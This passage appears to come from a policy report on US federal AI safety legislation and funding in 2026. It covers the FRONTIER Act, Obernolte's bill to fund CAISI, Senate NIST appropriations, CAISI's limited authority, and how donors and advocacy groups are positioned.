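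The main federal safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would instead make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Those duties would cost money, but they don't include a minimum safety budget. By 1 December, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, was rewriting it and might proceed without the other, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reported changes add audits of AI that helps build new AI, but don't require a set share of spending to go to safety.

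The most direct proposal for public money is H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte told a House hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrawn it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. $100 million would be a tenth of Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, but by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills it passed that summer had reached the House floor.

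The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary proposes $1.1 billion for NIST but doesn't specify an amount for CAISI. In mid-November, the government was running on temporary funding that expired on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

More money alone might not give CAISI much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that no AI company or federal agency is legally required to follow its advice, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, though the ratio is eight or nine using the budgets given earlier. Recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that the British institute found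 and none that CAISI found. The British institute can't compel companies either, but it has closer ties to the rest of its government.

Donations don't need a vote in Congress, but they can work against public funding. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich AI company employees to find only a few established policy groups to support, most of them committed to the same political strategy. Several prominent groups rejected the Great American AI Act, the draft package from Trahan and Obernolte that would have strengthened and funded CAISI, because it would also have overridden many state AI laws. One of these groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, wants donors to support a wider range of groups, including some willing to accept limits on state laws in exchange for federal measures like these.
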